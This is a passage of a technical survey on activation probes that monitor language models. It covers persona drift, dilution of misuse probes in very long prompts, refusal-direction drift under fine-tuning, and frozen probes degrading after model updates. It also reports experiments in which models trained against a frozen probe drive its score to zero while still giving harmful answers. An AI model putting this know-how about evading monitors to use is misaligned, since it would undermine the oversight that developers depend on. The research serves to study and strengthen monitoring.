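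In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real text. In a later extension, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost zero for GPT-6. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. Both results are evidence against a slow build-up specific to one conversation.

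The size of the effect is uncertain. The main judge found an average gap of 0.165 across the sessions. However, five judges disagreed about whether the average was positive or negative, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. In addition, most models were continuing a transcript that another model had written.

These results seem to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models near the assistant end, but the measures differ. A model might remain a conventional assistant while it writes code and still be less guarded when asked about its preferences. Ding and colleagues also steered a model along one candidate axis and could not restore the behavioural score, which suggests that activations can shift here without a matching change in behaviour.

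Despite these differences, neither study found that drift depends mainly on the number of turns. An operator who tests a monitor only on long coding sessions may therefore miss failures that would appear in a short conversation about loneliness or machine consciousness.

### Sudden change

A small exploratory experiment with Llama 3.1 70B suggests a different pattern. Of its 26 dialogues, 14 tested an instruction never to use contractions and 12 tested safety instructions. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, and in 20 of these the change looked sharp, most often around turn 10. Activations in two layers predicted with 85.7% accuracy whether a dialogue would end in a violation.

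Turn 10 should not be treated as a general threshold, because the result comes from so few dialogues and only one model. All 12 safety dialogues ended in violations, so there are none without a violation to compare them with. Breaking a rule about contractions is also different from losing the assistant persona.

Even a gradual process would look sudden in these measurements, because the experiment recorded activations only every five turns and a rule is either broken or not. For example, if the log-odds of a violation rise by 1 per turn and reach zero at turn 10, the probability of a violation is 0.7% at turn 5, 50% at turn 10 and 99.3% at turn 15. Bigelow and colleagues' formula also makes a gradual process look sudden.

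If drift works this way, a monitor that measures the underlying quantity could give several turns' warning, while one that detects only bad behaviour would give almost none. In the 26 dialogues, activations at turn 5 predicted eventual violations with 71.4% accuracy. This is lower than the 81% accuracy of always predicting a violation, since 21 of the 26 dialogues ended in one.

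## Tests of misuse probes on very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether probes can find a short request for help with a cyberattack in a prompt as long as an entire code repository. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and ran them on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

### Data and thresholds

The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks.

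To build long harmless prompts, the researchers added GitHub repositories on related subjects to ordinary coding requests. The 812 test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built long attacks similarly, placing a harmful request before the code, after it or just before the last repository. Because both kinds of prompt contain the same sort of filler, a probe can't tell them apart by length. The researchers removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the underlying requests also appeared in the training data. Most of the reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of attacks out of 231, so the final test probably used about that many.

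Each probe's threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted average of error rates on separate validation prompts. The weights were 50 for the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the share of missed attacks, and 2 for the false-positive rate on harmless cybersecurity questions. The validation prompts were all short, so the choice of threshold did not take long inputs into account.

### Pooling a million scores

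Suppose a harmful passage has 200 tokens that each score +5, every other token scores −1, and the monitor flags a prompt that scores above 0. If the probe averages over all tokens, a prompt of 1,000 tokens scores

(200 × 5 − 800) / 1,000 = 0.2,

and the monitor flags it. In a prompt of a million tokens, the same passage gives

(200 × 5 − 999,800) / 1,000,000 ≈ −0.999.

A completely harmless prompt scores −1. A lower threshold could separate the two only if harmless prompts varied by less than about a thousandth.

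An attention probe tries to avoid this by learning which tokens matter. It gives each token a weight as well as a score and computes

score = Σ *aⱼsⱼ* / Σ *aⱼ*,

where *sⱼ* is the score of token *j* and *aⱼ* is its weight. Suppose each harmful token has a weight of about 148 (e⁵) and every other token has a weight of 1. In the short prompt, the harmful passage gets 97% of the total weight and the prompt scores 4.84. In the long prompt, it gets only 2.9%, and the score is −0.83. Learned weights delay the dilution but do not prevent it.

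Taking the highest score does prevent it, because extra harmless text cannot lower a maximum. However, each additional stretch of text is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless window has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt with 1,000 independent windows raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time. With 900,000 windows the figure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^900,000 ≈ 59%.

Real windows overlap and resemble each other, so the true rate would be lower. With independent windows, reducing the rate to 1% would require a chance per window of about one in 90 million. If scores followed a normal distribution, raising the threshold from 4.75 to 5.6 standard deviations would be enough. Real scores may have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, and short validation prompts contain too little text to reveal them.

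Two of the probes combine averaging with a maximum. In 2025 Cunningham and colleagues proposed a moving average that weights each new token and the previous average equally, so the last five tokens carry 97% of the weight. The prompt's score is the highest value this average reaches. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments moves a ten-token window along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest one. In the example, the harmful passage fills whole windows, so the prompt scores +5 however long it is. A single stray token scoring +5 would raise an evenly weighted window only to −0.4.

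### Results on long prompts and conversations

The table shows error rates in per cent. All probes except the one marked otherwise were trained without long prompts. The last row is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the input.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
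| Linear probe, average | 99.13 | 0.5 | 63.32 | 8.20 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 5.41 | 75.41 |
| Attention probe | 87.88 | 0.0 | 35.91 | 3.28 |
| Maximum-based probe with 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.14 | 20.85 | 9.84 |
| Selected probe, highest rolling mean | 3.03 | 1.23 | 26.25 | 11.48 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34 | 1.17 | 29.34 | 4.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06 | 0.7 | 13.51 | 19.67 |

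The results on long prompts are close to what the arithmetic implies. The averaging linear probe missed nearly every long attack, although it missed only 13.69% of short ones. The maximum-based probe, which adds up 20 separate maxima, caught every long attack but also flagged most harmless long prompts. It had flagged just 1.12% of short harmless prompts, so an operator who tested only those would not have expected the false alarms on long ones.

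In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe missed most of the attacks and flagged none of the harmless long prompts. This contradicts their description of its problem as too many false alarms on long inputs.

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. For example, if an activation has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, one layer produces about 7.4 gigabytes for a single prompt of 900,000 tokens. The selected probe was nearly as accurate without this expense, but its false-positive rate of 1.23% is still high for a large service.

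The multi-turn results were much weaker. In these synthetic conversations, the user begins with harmless or ambiguous questions and becomes openly malicious over several turns. The selected probe missed 68 of 259 attacks. Length is unlikely to be the main reason, because the probe trained on long prompts missed slightly more. The 41 training examples may have been too few, or the harmful intent may have been clear only from several turns together, which a ten-token window can't capture. The conversations may also have shifted the model's persona, which the researchers did not measure. The linear probe with a moving average missed few attacks but flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

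### Did pooling fail, or did the activations change?

A probe could miss a long attack because its pooling rule hides the signal or because the preceding text changes the activations that carry it. The two linear probes in the table allow a fairly clean comparison, because the researchers trained them the same way and changed only the pooling rule afterwards. Replacing averaging with the second rule cut missed attacks from 99.13% to 1.73%, while false alarms rose only to 13.55%. If the long text had erased the signal, the second probe should have flagged attacks about as rarely as harmless prompts, so the signal was still there and averaging had hidden it.

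The selected probe provides even stronger evidence, because it caught 97% of long attacks with few false alarms while using weights and a threshold from short prompts. If long text changed the activations, it did not change them enough to matter for most of these requests.

Such a change was possible only for requests placed later in the prompt, because later text does not affect earlier activations. A harmful request at the start produces the same activations whatever code follows it. The main results combine all three positions, so they don't show whether the missed attacks came mostly from the end of the prompt.

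The results also don't show what causes the false alarms. A million-token input contains many windows, any of which could score high, but scores on harmless code might also rise as the preceding text gets longer. Comparing the share of high-scoring windows near the beginning and end of the same harmless prompts would help distinguish the two explanations.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tried to separate these causes on inputs of up to about 6,500 tokens. The kNNGuard method has no trained probe. It compares the activation at a prompt's last token with those of 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples, and the 13 most similar examples vote. Ronchetti tested this on harmful content with two small models and averaged the results:

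| Inputs and method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Up to 256 tokens, short examples | 0.742 |
| Over 1,000 tokens, short examples | 0.554 |
| Over 1,000 tokens, longer examples | 0.722 |
| Over 1,000 tokens, longer examples and a score at every 256th token | 0.828 |

In the last row, the method averages the two highest scores. Using longer examples helped even though the method still read only the last token, which suggests that activations at that token shift with length. Longer examples may also differ from short ones in subject or style, so length may not explain the whole gain.

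The further gain from pooling is harder to interpret. Ronchetti says pooling helps because a single activation dilutes the signal from short harmful passages. But the harmful topic ran through most of these prompts, and a separate text model could detect it about equally well from the first, middle or last 256 tokens.

This apparent shift does not contradict the Gemini results. The similarity between two activations depends on all their dimensions, but movement at right angles to a linear probe's weights does not change the probe's output. Also, information about an early harmful passage can reach the last token only through the model's attention.

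Pooling can also reduce performance. In Ronchetti's second task, the method had to judge whether an answer agreed with a long passage. Scoring every 256th token reduced AUROC from 0.607 to 0.562, because the answer came at the end of the prompt and most of the scored tokens came before it.

A probe might also have learned to respond to length. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that look for malicious instructions in the documents and web pages an AI agent reads. In the usual test, seven numbers describing text lengths and the position in the conversation were enough for an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, without any activations. When the researchers removed only the malicious text, standard probes still flagged a median of 80% of cases across six models. Adding such clean versions and harmless look-alikes to the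 training data reduced this to 17%. A probe with this flaw could fail on longer inputs even if its pooling rule worked and the model represented harm as before.

### Typos disturb activations only briefly

Some changes to the text affect activations strongly, but the effect soon fades. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, replaced single letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. At the affected token, the activation turned by an average of 43 to 56 degrees in three models. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of that change remained.

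Which tokens a probe reads matters a great deal. The researchers trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts from the last token of the user's message. They then added about three small typing errors per message, mostly near the end. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but choosing a new threshold could not restore the original operating point. A more complex classifier at the same token did no better, whereas probes that pooled over the whole message lost at most half a percentage point.

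Errors throughout the text had a different effect. With a typo in every second word, the probe that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8 points, because its average included all the damaged tokens. The probes that used attention or a maximum lost about 4 points.

David and colleagues also appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and retrained the linear probe to read the end of it. By then the disturbance from the first kind of error had mostly faded, and the loss shrank from 12 points to 0.6. This remedy works only if the disturbance is brief. A change of persona can last for many turns, so reading a few tokens later would probably not help.

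### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

An operator can combine a probe with a language model in a cascade by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one, and sends the rest to the language model.

Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade, in which a probe passes some prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The cascade can do better than Flash because the probe and Flash make different mistakes. For instance, the probe may confidently clear a harmless prompt that Flash would have flagged. The gain is uncertain, though, because the error bars are wide and the researchers picked the best setting using the test data. They give two figures for the share of prompts passed on at this setting, 8% in the main text and about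 3% in an appendix.

Whether the probe or the language model does better on its own depends on the weight given to missed attacks. With the weights described above, Flash had a weighted error of 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. In an earlier version of the analysis, where missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5, the probe did better, with 0.88% against 1.32% for Flash.

A cascade cannot make up for a probe that dilutes the signal. In the earlier example, a long attack scored −0.999 and a harmless prompt −1. Because these scores are so close, the system would either clear both prompts without running the language model or send nearly every long prompt to it.

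The language model may also miss the attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model than Flash, missed 55.41% of long attacks. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found the same weakness in 15 configurations of language models built to detect harmful text. They surrounded short harmful passages with harmless Wikipedia text. As the input grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the average share of harmful inputs detected fell from 76% to 25%. When they repeated the harmful passage instead of adding harmless text, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Diluting the harmful text thus caused most of the loss, but length alone also reduced detection.

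Splitting the input into chunks and classifying each one improved detection. A probe that scores windows could reduce the compute this takes by identifying which chunk the language model should check, although each extra chunk adds another chance of a false alarm.

### What developers disclose about deployed probes

Google's published tests cover very long inputs in detail but don't include error rates from live traffic. Kramár and colleagues used prepared datasets and tested the probes only on user inputs, not on the model's replies.

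Cunningham and colleagues (2025) warned that averaging fails on long inputs, but they tested their probes only offline. Anthropic has since published some live results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations throughout the exchange, including the reply. In training, the researchers average the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single high score does not trigger an alarm. In use, they replace this with a moving average. If the score exceeds a threshold, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines both scores.

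Anthropic ran this system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. If harmful requests are rare, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. We can't tell from the trial how many harmful requests the system missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

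Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports one rate for all traffic, so it doesn't show how the system performed on long conversations. In the offline comparison of probe designs, the researchers cut off test inputs at 20,000 tokens, about a fiftieth of the length of Google's longest prompts. According to the paper, the new system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor.

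Kale and Vishwanath note that Anthropic also uses probes in many of its products to detect malicious instructions in the tool outputs that agents read. The error rates they report come from open models in simulated applications, so those rates do not show how often Anthropic's probes raise false alarms.

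## Following safety directions through training

Unlike long inputs and changes of persona, training changes a model's weights. Developers often save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, which researchers can use to follow a safety direction over time. They either recompute the direction at each checkpoint, using the same texts and formula, or fit a new probe to each one.

Both methods show whether and where a property can still be read from the activations. Neither tests a monitor already in use, because an operator's probe keeps its old weights when the model changes.

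### Comparing an old direction with a new one

The usual measure is the cosine between the original direction *r*₀ and the direction *r*ₜ computed at checkpoint *t*:

cos θ = *r*₀·*r*ₜ / (|*r*₀| |*r*ₜ|).

A value of 1 means the two point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

An old direction can still work when its cosine with the new one is low. The earlier example showed this for a 30-degree turn, and it also holds at much larger angles. Suppose harmful and harmless activations differ on average by 3 units along *r*₀, and training adds a difference of 9 units at right angles to it. The cosine is then 3/√(3² + 9²), or about 0.32, an angle of 72 degrees, but a frozen probe along *r*₀ works exactly as before.

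A monitor can also fail when the cosine is 1. If training moves all activations 3 units backwards along *r*₀, the direction stays the same, but the monitor in the earlier worked example would catch 1% of harmful texts instead of 75%.

### The refusal direction during fine-tuning

Researchers have studied the refusal direction most closely. It is the difference between a model's average activations on malicious instructions and on harmless ones, and removing it from the activations makes a chat model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

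In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal direction as they fine-tuned the chat versions of LLaMA2 7B, LLaMA3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They used 6,659 examples of step-by-step reasoning and 10,000 general dialogues, with no harmful examples added. They trained each model with LoRA for ten epochs (passes through the data) and recomputed the direction in every layer during training.

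The direction drifted in all three models, and the drift was largest during the first epoch. Du and colleagues suggest this is because training error is highest at the start, which makes the weight updates larger. In the LLaMA models, the drift tended to increase with depth. In Qwen2, it was largest in the middle layers but also large in the deep layers.

The models also became much less safe. To test whether drift was a cause, the researchers added a penalty to the training objective:

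total loss = ordinary loss + α Σ |*r·h*ₜ − *r·h*₀|.

Here *h*₀ is a token's activation before fine-tuning and *h*ₜ is its activation now, and the sum covers all layers and all tokens in the training answers. If a token's activation measured 4 along the refusal direction before fine-tuning and measures 2.5 now, that adds 1.5α to the loss. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction adds nothing to the loss, so the model can still use other directions to learn the task.

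A strong penalty throughout training reduced harmful answers but also hurt performance on the task. Du and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only at the start, when the direction drifts fastest, then trained normally. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples to the data. Each cell in the table gives the average success rate across six sets of harmful prompts, followed by accuracy on the reasoning task, both in per cent.

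| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Early penalty | Early penalty and safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 6.1 / 41.6 | 61.2 / 66.0 | 20.5 / 66.4 | 12.9 / 67.0 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 5.7 / 73.6 | 71.3 / 76.6 | 37.9 / 77.0 | 9.2 / 76.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9 / 63.4 | 69.1 / 75.0 | 33.5 / 75.6 | 17.6 / 76.0 |

The penalty kept the refusal direction closer to its original position, especially in deep layers, and barely reduced task performance. It also helped when the researchers added 100 harmful examples to LLaMA2's training data. Attacks succeeded 67.1% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 15.2% of the time with the full method.

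These results support the idea that drift contributes to the loss of safety, but they don't isolate its effect. The safety examples alone reduced LLaMA2's attack success rate to 35.3%. On LLaMA3, a rival method called SWAT reached 11.0% with the same examples, close to the 9.2% in the table, without using the refusal direction. SWAT shifts more of the early learning to the parts of the model that affect safety least. The penalty may also help partly by limiting change in general. Applying an equally strong penalty along a random direction would show how much of the benefit depends on the refusal direction.

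Some movement also occurs by chance. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, repeated the same LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen3-1.7B with different random seeds. They recorded which features of a sparse autoencoder tended to be active together and compared the 10,000 strongest links, but did not study a safety direction. About 300 of these links differed between the original model and each fine-tuned version, and about 185 differed between two runs that varied only in their seed. With DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the change from the original model was hardly larger than the variation between runs. A single comparison of two checkpoints can therefore make the effect of training look more specific than it is.

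### Weaker signals and moved directions

Fine-tuning can lower an old probe's scores on harmful activations either by weakening the refusal signal or by turning its direction. Suppose harmless activations average (0, 0) and harmful ones average (4, 0), so the refusal direction is (1, 0). One kind of fine-tuning moves the harmful average to (1, 0), and another moves it to (1, 3.87). The average harmful score along the old direction falls from 4 to 1 in both cases. In the first case, the signal is weaker but its direction hasn't changed, so refitting the probe cannot restore the lost separation. In the second, the averages are still 4 units apart but the direction has turned by about 76 degrees, so a refitted probe would recover the full separation.

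Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, make a similar distinction for a region of activation space. They describe refusal with several directions instead of one, and the region contains every combination of them with non-negative weights. Their "anchored" analysis measures how strongly a fine-tuned model's activations extend into the original region. Their "comparative" analysis computes the region again after fine-tuning and measures how far it has turned:

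drift = 1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖\*,

where the columns of B₀ and Bₜ are the k old and new directions, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to each other within each set. The symbol ‖·‖\* stands for the sum of the matrix's singular values. With a single direction, the formula reduces to 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine.

Fine-tuning LLaMA-3.1-8B on only 10 harmful examples moved activations for harmful prompts out of their original region and rotated the region itself. Attacks succeeded more often as both changes grew. The first change is hard to interpret alone, because activations that have simply moved with the region also seem to have left its original position. It would clearly point to a weaker signal only if the region had not rotated.

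Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's remedy keeps the original weights fixed and trains small modules that edit the activations. A penalty discourages edits inside the original refusal region:

penalty = average of ‖P(*h*′ − *h*)‖²,

where *h* and *h*′ are the activation before and after the edit, and P keeps only the part of the edit that lies in the space spanned by the refusal directions. Attack success rates stayed close to those of the original models, with competitive results on the tasks. The penalty covers each edit where it happens, however, so an edit in an early layer could still change the refusal signal further on.

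Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, found a case that looks more like a weakened signal than a rotated one. They compared Llama-2 7B with a version fine-tuned on medical data, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. After fine-tuning, the old refusal direction separated the two groups less well, and so did a newly computed direction and a third computed from half of the prompts and tested on the other half. If the direction had only rotated, the new directions would have separated the groups as well as the old one did before fine-tuning.

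The layer the researchers studied also added about a quarter less to the activations along each refusal direction. Almost none of this loss came from changes to the layer's own weights, so earlier layers must have passed on a weaker signal. The old direction still had its effect on behaviour, and the model resisted more attacks after the researchers built that direction into its weights.

### Persona vectors

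"Persona Vectors" (2025) also kept the original directions fixed and measured how activations moved along them. It fine-tuned chat models on data designed to make them evil, sycophantic (too eager to agree) or prone to inventing facts. The change in each trait correlated strongly with the movement along its vector. One dataset contained only mathematics problems with wrong answers, yet training on it made the model show all three traits.

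The vectors also helped to predict such changes before training. The researchers measured how much further a dataset's answers lay along a vector than the model's own answers to the same prompts. Training on datasets with a larger difference usually produced more of the trait. The measure also worked on real conversations, where training on the highest-scoring examples increased a trait more than training on random ones.

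To prevent the changes, they added the vector for the unwanted trait during training and removed it afterwards. The added vector already supplies what the data would otherwise teach, so training changes the weights less in that direction. The trained models showed less of the trait and kept nearly all of their general knowledge. Like Du and colleagues' penalty, the method uses a known direction to limit what fine-tuning changes.

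The correlations suggest that the original vectors kept their meaning through fine-tuning, at least for averages over many answers. They do not measure how often a monitor based on such a vector would raise a false alarm in individual conversations.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed the vectors through a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The researchers used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints, and computed vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at up to 17 of those checkpoints. Early checkpoints can't follow instructions, so the researchers had them continue descriptions of a character called Alex, who, for example, "operates with intent to cause harm".

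The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of this initial training. Their cosine with the vectors from the end of that training was only about 0.3, but they still steered the finished chat model towards the intended traits. This is less surprising given that two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01. A push along a direction with a cosine of 0.3 moves the activation 30% as far along the final vector as an equal push along that vector. Vectors from later checkpoints generally had stronger effects.

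Later training stages weakened the model's response to the impoliteness, evil and sycophancy vectors. The effect of the impoliteness vector fell during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and the effects of the other two fell mainly during DPO. A vector that steers the model less may still be as good for reading a trait, since training may have made the model less likely to act on the same representation.

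The results were similar for another open model, Apertus-8B, except that vectors for evil extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished chat model.

### New probes after ordinary training

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found that newly fitted probes usually did better after post-training, whereas they should do worse if training makes a property harder to read. Its tests included whether probes could tell true statements from false ones that differed only in the answer, such as whether someone served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. In the Qwen2.5 family, new probes made fewer ranking errors on the chat model than on its base model at all seven sizes. In OLMo-3, post-training also reduced errors, and the reduction was already present after supervised fine-tuning. But on two newer Qwen chat models with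 27 billion parameters, the error was about 0.005 higher than expected from the trend for base models.

The number of labelled examples affects these comparisons. In Wu and Wei's fitted curves, probes on the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to their best performance, while those on the largest needed 240. A refitted probe may therefore perform poorly because it had too little data, not because the model has lost the information.

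Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared refitted probes with the model's own answers. Their test has no direct connection to safety. Each prompt pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting words and then asks which task belongs to one of the names. In OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the refitted probes from 78.7% to 95.3% and reduced the model's wrong answers from 194 to 58 out of 400. Later training stages changed little.

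When developers trained a version of OLMo-3-7B to write code, the model's accuracy with ten pairs fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, but refitted probes showed no clear trend. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that this does not prove that the information stayed constant. In another of their comparisons over the same kind of training, refitted probes got worse.

A probe may find the right answer inside a model that gives the wrong one, but it cannot establish where the failure happens. Ravulapalli and Chadha show this with a small example. Suppose the right answer Z is either 0 or 1, and the model gives option 0 a score of 0 and option 1 a score of Z − 2. Option 1 then scores −2 or −1, so the model always chooses option 0. A probe could be right every time the model is wrong, but the model's final scores also determine Z exactly, so the information has reached the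 output and the error comes only from choosing the highest score.

In the comparison where refitted probes got worse, their accuracy fell from 86.4% to 79.2%, while a frozen probe's fell to 71.4%. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the accuracy the frozen probe lost. The rest may have been lost because the information became harder to read, but this comparison cannot separate that from the limits of the probe.

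### Training against a probe

In all these experiments, training changed the activations as a side effect. Developers can also use a probe's score as a training signal, but optimising a model against a monitor can make the monitor unreliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests whether updating the probe during training avoids this problem.

The researchers began with two models that readily answer harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal direction had been removed. They fitted a probe to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. At each training step, the model wrote new answers and the probe gave every token a score *z*, with positive values meaning harmful. The model's weights then changed to reduce the average of

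max(0, 1 + *z*),

which is zero once *z* is −1 or lower. A second term kept the model's behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original.

They compared three ways of handling the probe. A frozen probe never changed. After each step, a continuously updated probe trained further from its current weights, while a retrained probe started from scratch. For both of these, they reused the original labelled answers but recomputed their activations with the changed model.

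Training against the frozen probe reduced the probe's penalty to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers, with a harmfulness score above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training against either the updated or the retrained probes substantially reduced harmful behaviour. In a separate experiment on honesty with Qwen3-14B, training against updated probes raised the share of honest answers under pressure from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe.

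The reduction in harm needs cautious interpretation because the trained models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Sometimes they reinterpreted the request, for instance by answering a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish". Many other answers were incoherent, especially those from Mistral. Answers in the honesty experiment stayed coherent.

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to see whether harmfulness was still readable. The table gives the new probes' AUROC at the best layer of each model trained against a single linear probe.

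| Probe used in training | Harmful behaviour | New probe on Mistral | New probe on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | High | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | Stayed high | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | Fell | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained | Fell | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Training against a set of 16 non-linear probes gave slightly lower values, between 0.84 and 0.87. New probes for dishonesty scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

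These figures come from familiar kinds of data. The harmfulness probes scored existing answers, so the test shows that the models still represented harm in text they were given. Whether they would reveal harm in their own later answers is harder to establish. The dishonesty probes did much worse on the benchmark that measured honesty under pressure. Their AUROC was 0.73 before training and between 0.69 and 0.72 afterwards, so training preserved a signal that was already weak.

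The updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, although new probes still separated the classes about as well as before. Part of this rotation may come from the fitting itself, since two probes fitted independently to the same unchanged model could also point in different directions.

The frozen probe failed because the scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together until the harmful ones were below the threshold. This kind of shift leaves a cosine at 1. In the Llama model, the frozen probe eventually flagged no harmful answers, while a new probe on the same model had an AUROC of 0.90.

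## Comparisons of frozen probes before and after a model update

Operators usually fine-tune, compress or replace a model for reasons unrelated to its monitor, and keep running the old probe. Two benchmarks from 2026 scored the same prompts with the same frozen probes before and after such updates. Their results seem to conflict. Duan found that fine-tuning often made probes much worse at ranking. Shire and Kim found almost no change in ranking, but one update raised the share of harmless prompts that the monitor flagged from 1% to 15%.

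### Twelve updates to two chat models

Duan started with two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and trained probes to detect harmful prompts, prompts with personal information, prompts about high-stakes situations, and dangerous prompts among safe ones that only sound dangerous. Duan calls the last of these probes a refusal monitor, although its labels mark whether a prompt is dangerous, not whether the model refuses it. Each probe read the last token at one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of each on different samples of the data.

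Five of the twelve updates quantized the model. Three others each added a LoRA adapter, trained on general instructions, on safety data or on removing personal information from text, and three more merged those adapters into the model's weights. The last used QLoRA to train on safety data. Three of the quantization methods were available only for Qwen, which left 21 updated models. Testing four properties at six layers with five probe versions gave 21 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 2,520 comparisons, or cells.

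Before the main run, Duan defined a "big drop" as an AUROC loss of at least 0.05 and an "operational failure" as an AUROC below 0.70 after the update.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantization (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
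| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization caused only 16 big drops in 840 cells. Duan suggests that this is because quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is not. With any cutoff for a big drop between 0.03 and 0.07, the rate stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for each kind of fine-tuning.

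The fine-tuning percentages come from only eight LoRA adapters, four for each model, and the merged versions are nearly exact copies of the unmerged ones. Duan's 95% confidence interval for LoRA, 40% to 47%, treats the 720 cells as independent, so it understates the uncertainty about the next fine-tuning run. However, repeating the safety training with three random seeds gave similar losses, so a single unlucky run does not explain them.

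The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is also hard to interpret because the QLoRA models were fine-tuned only on safety data, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of data. The higher rate for QLoRA may therefore come partly from the data rather than from quantizing the model first.

In 42 cells, Duan trained new probes on the updated model's activations, and these recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. At that rate, if an update lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85, a new probe would reach about 0.948. So in most of these cells, the property was still readable from the new activations, but the old probe's weights no longer fit them. In 12 cells that allowed the comparison, probes on the model's reply lost more AUROC than probes on the prompt (0.082 versus 0.030).

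### Which probes failed most

Results varied more across the four properties than across the three kinds of fine-tuning. The figures below cover all updates, including quantization. The last column gives the median change in the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, in percentage points.

| Property | AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures | Change in true positives |
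|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 |
| Dangerous or only sounding so | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 |

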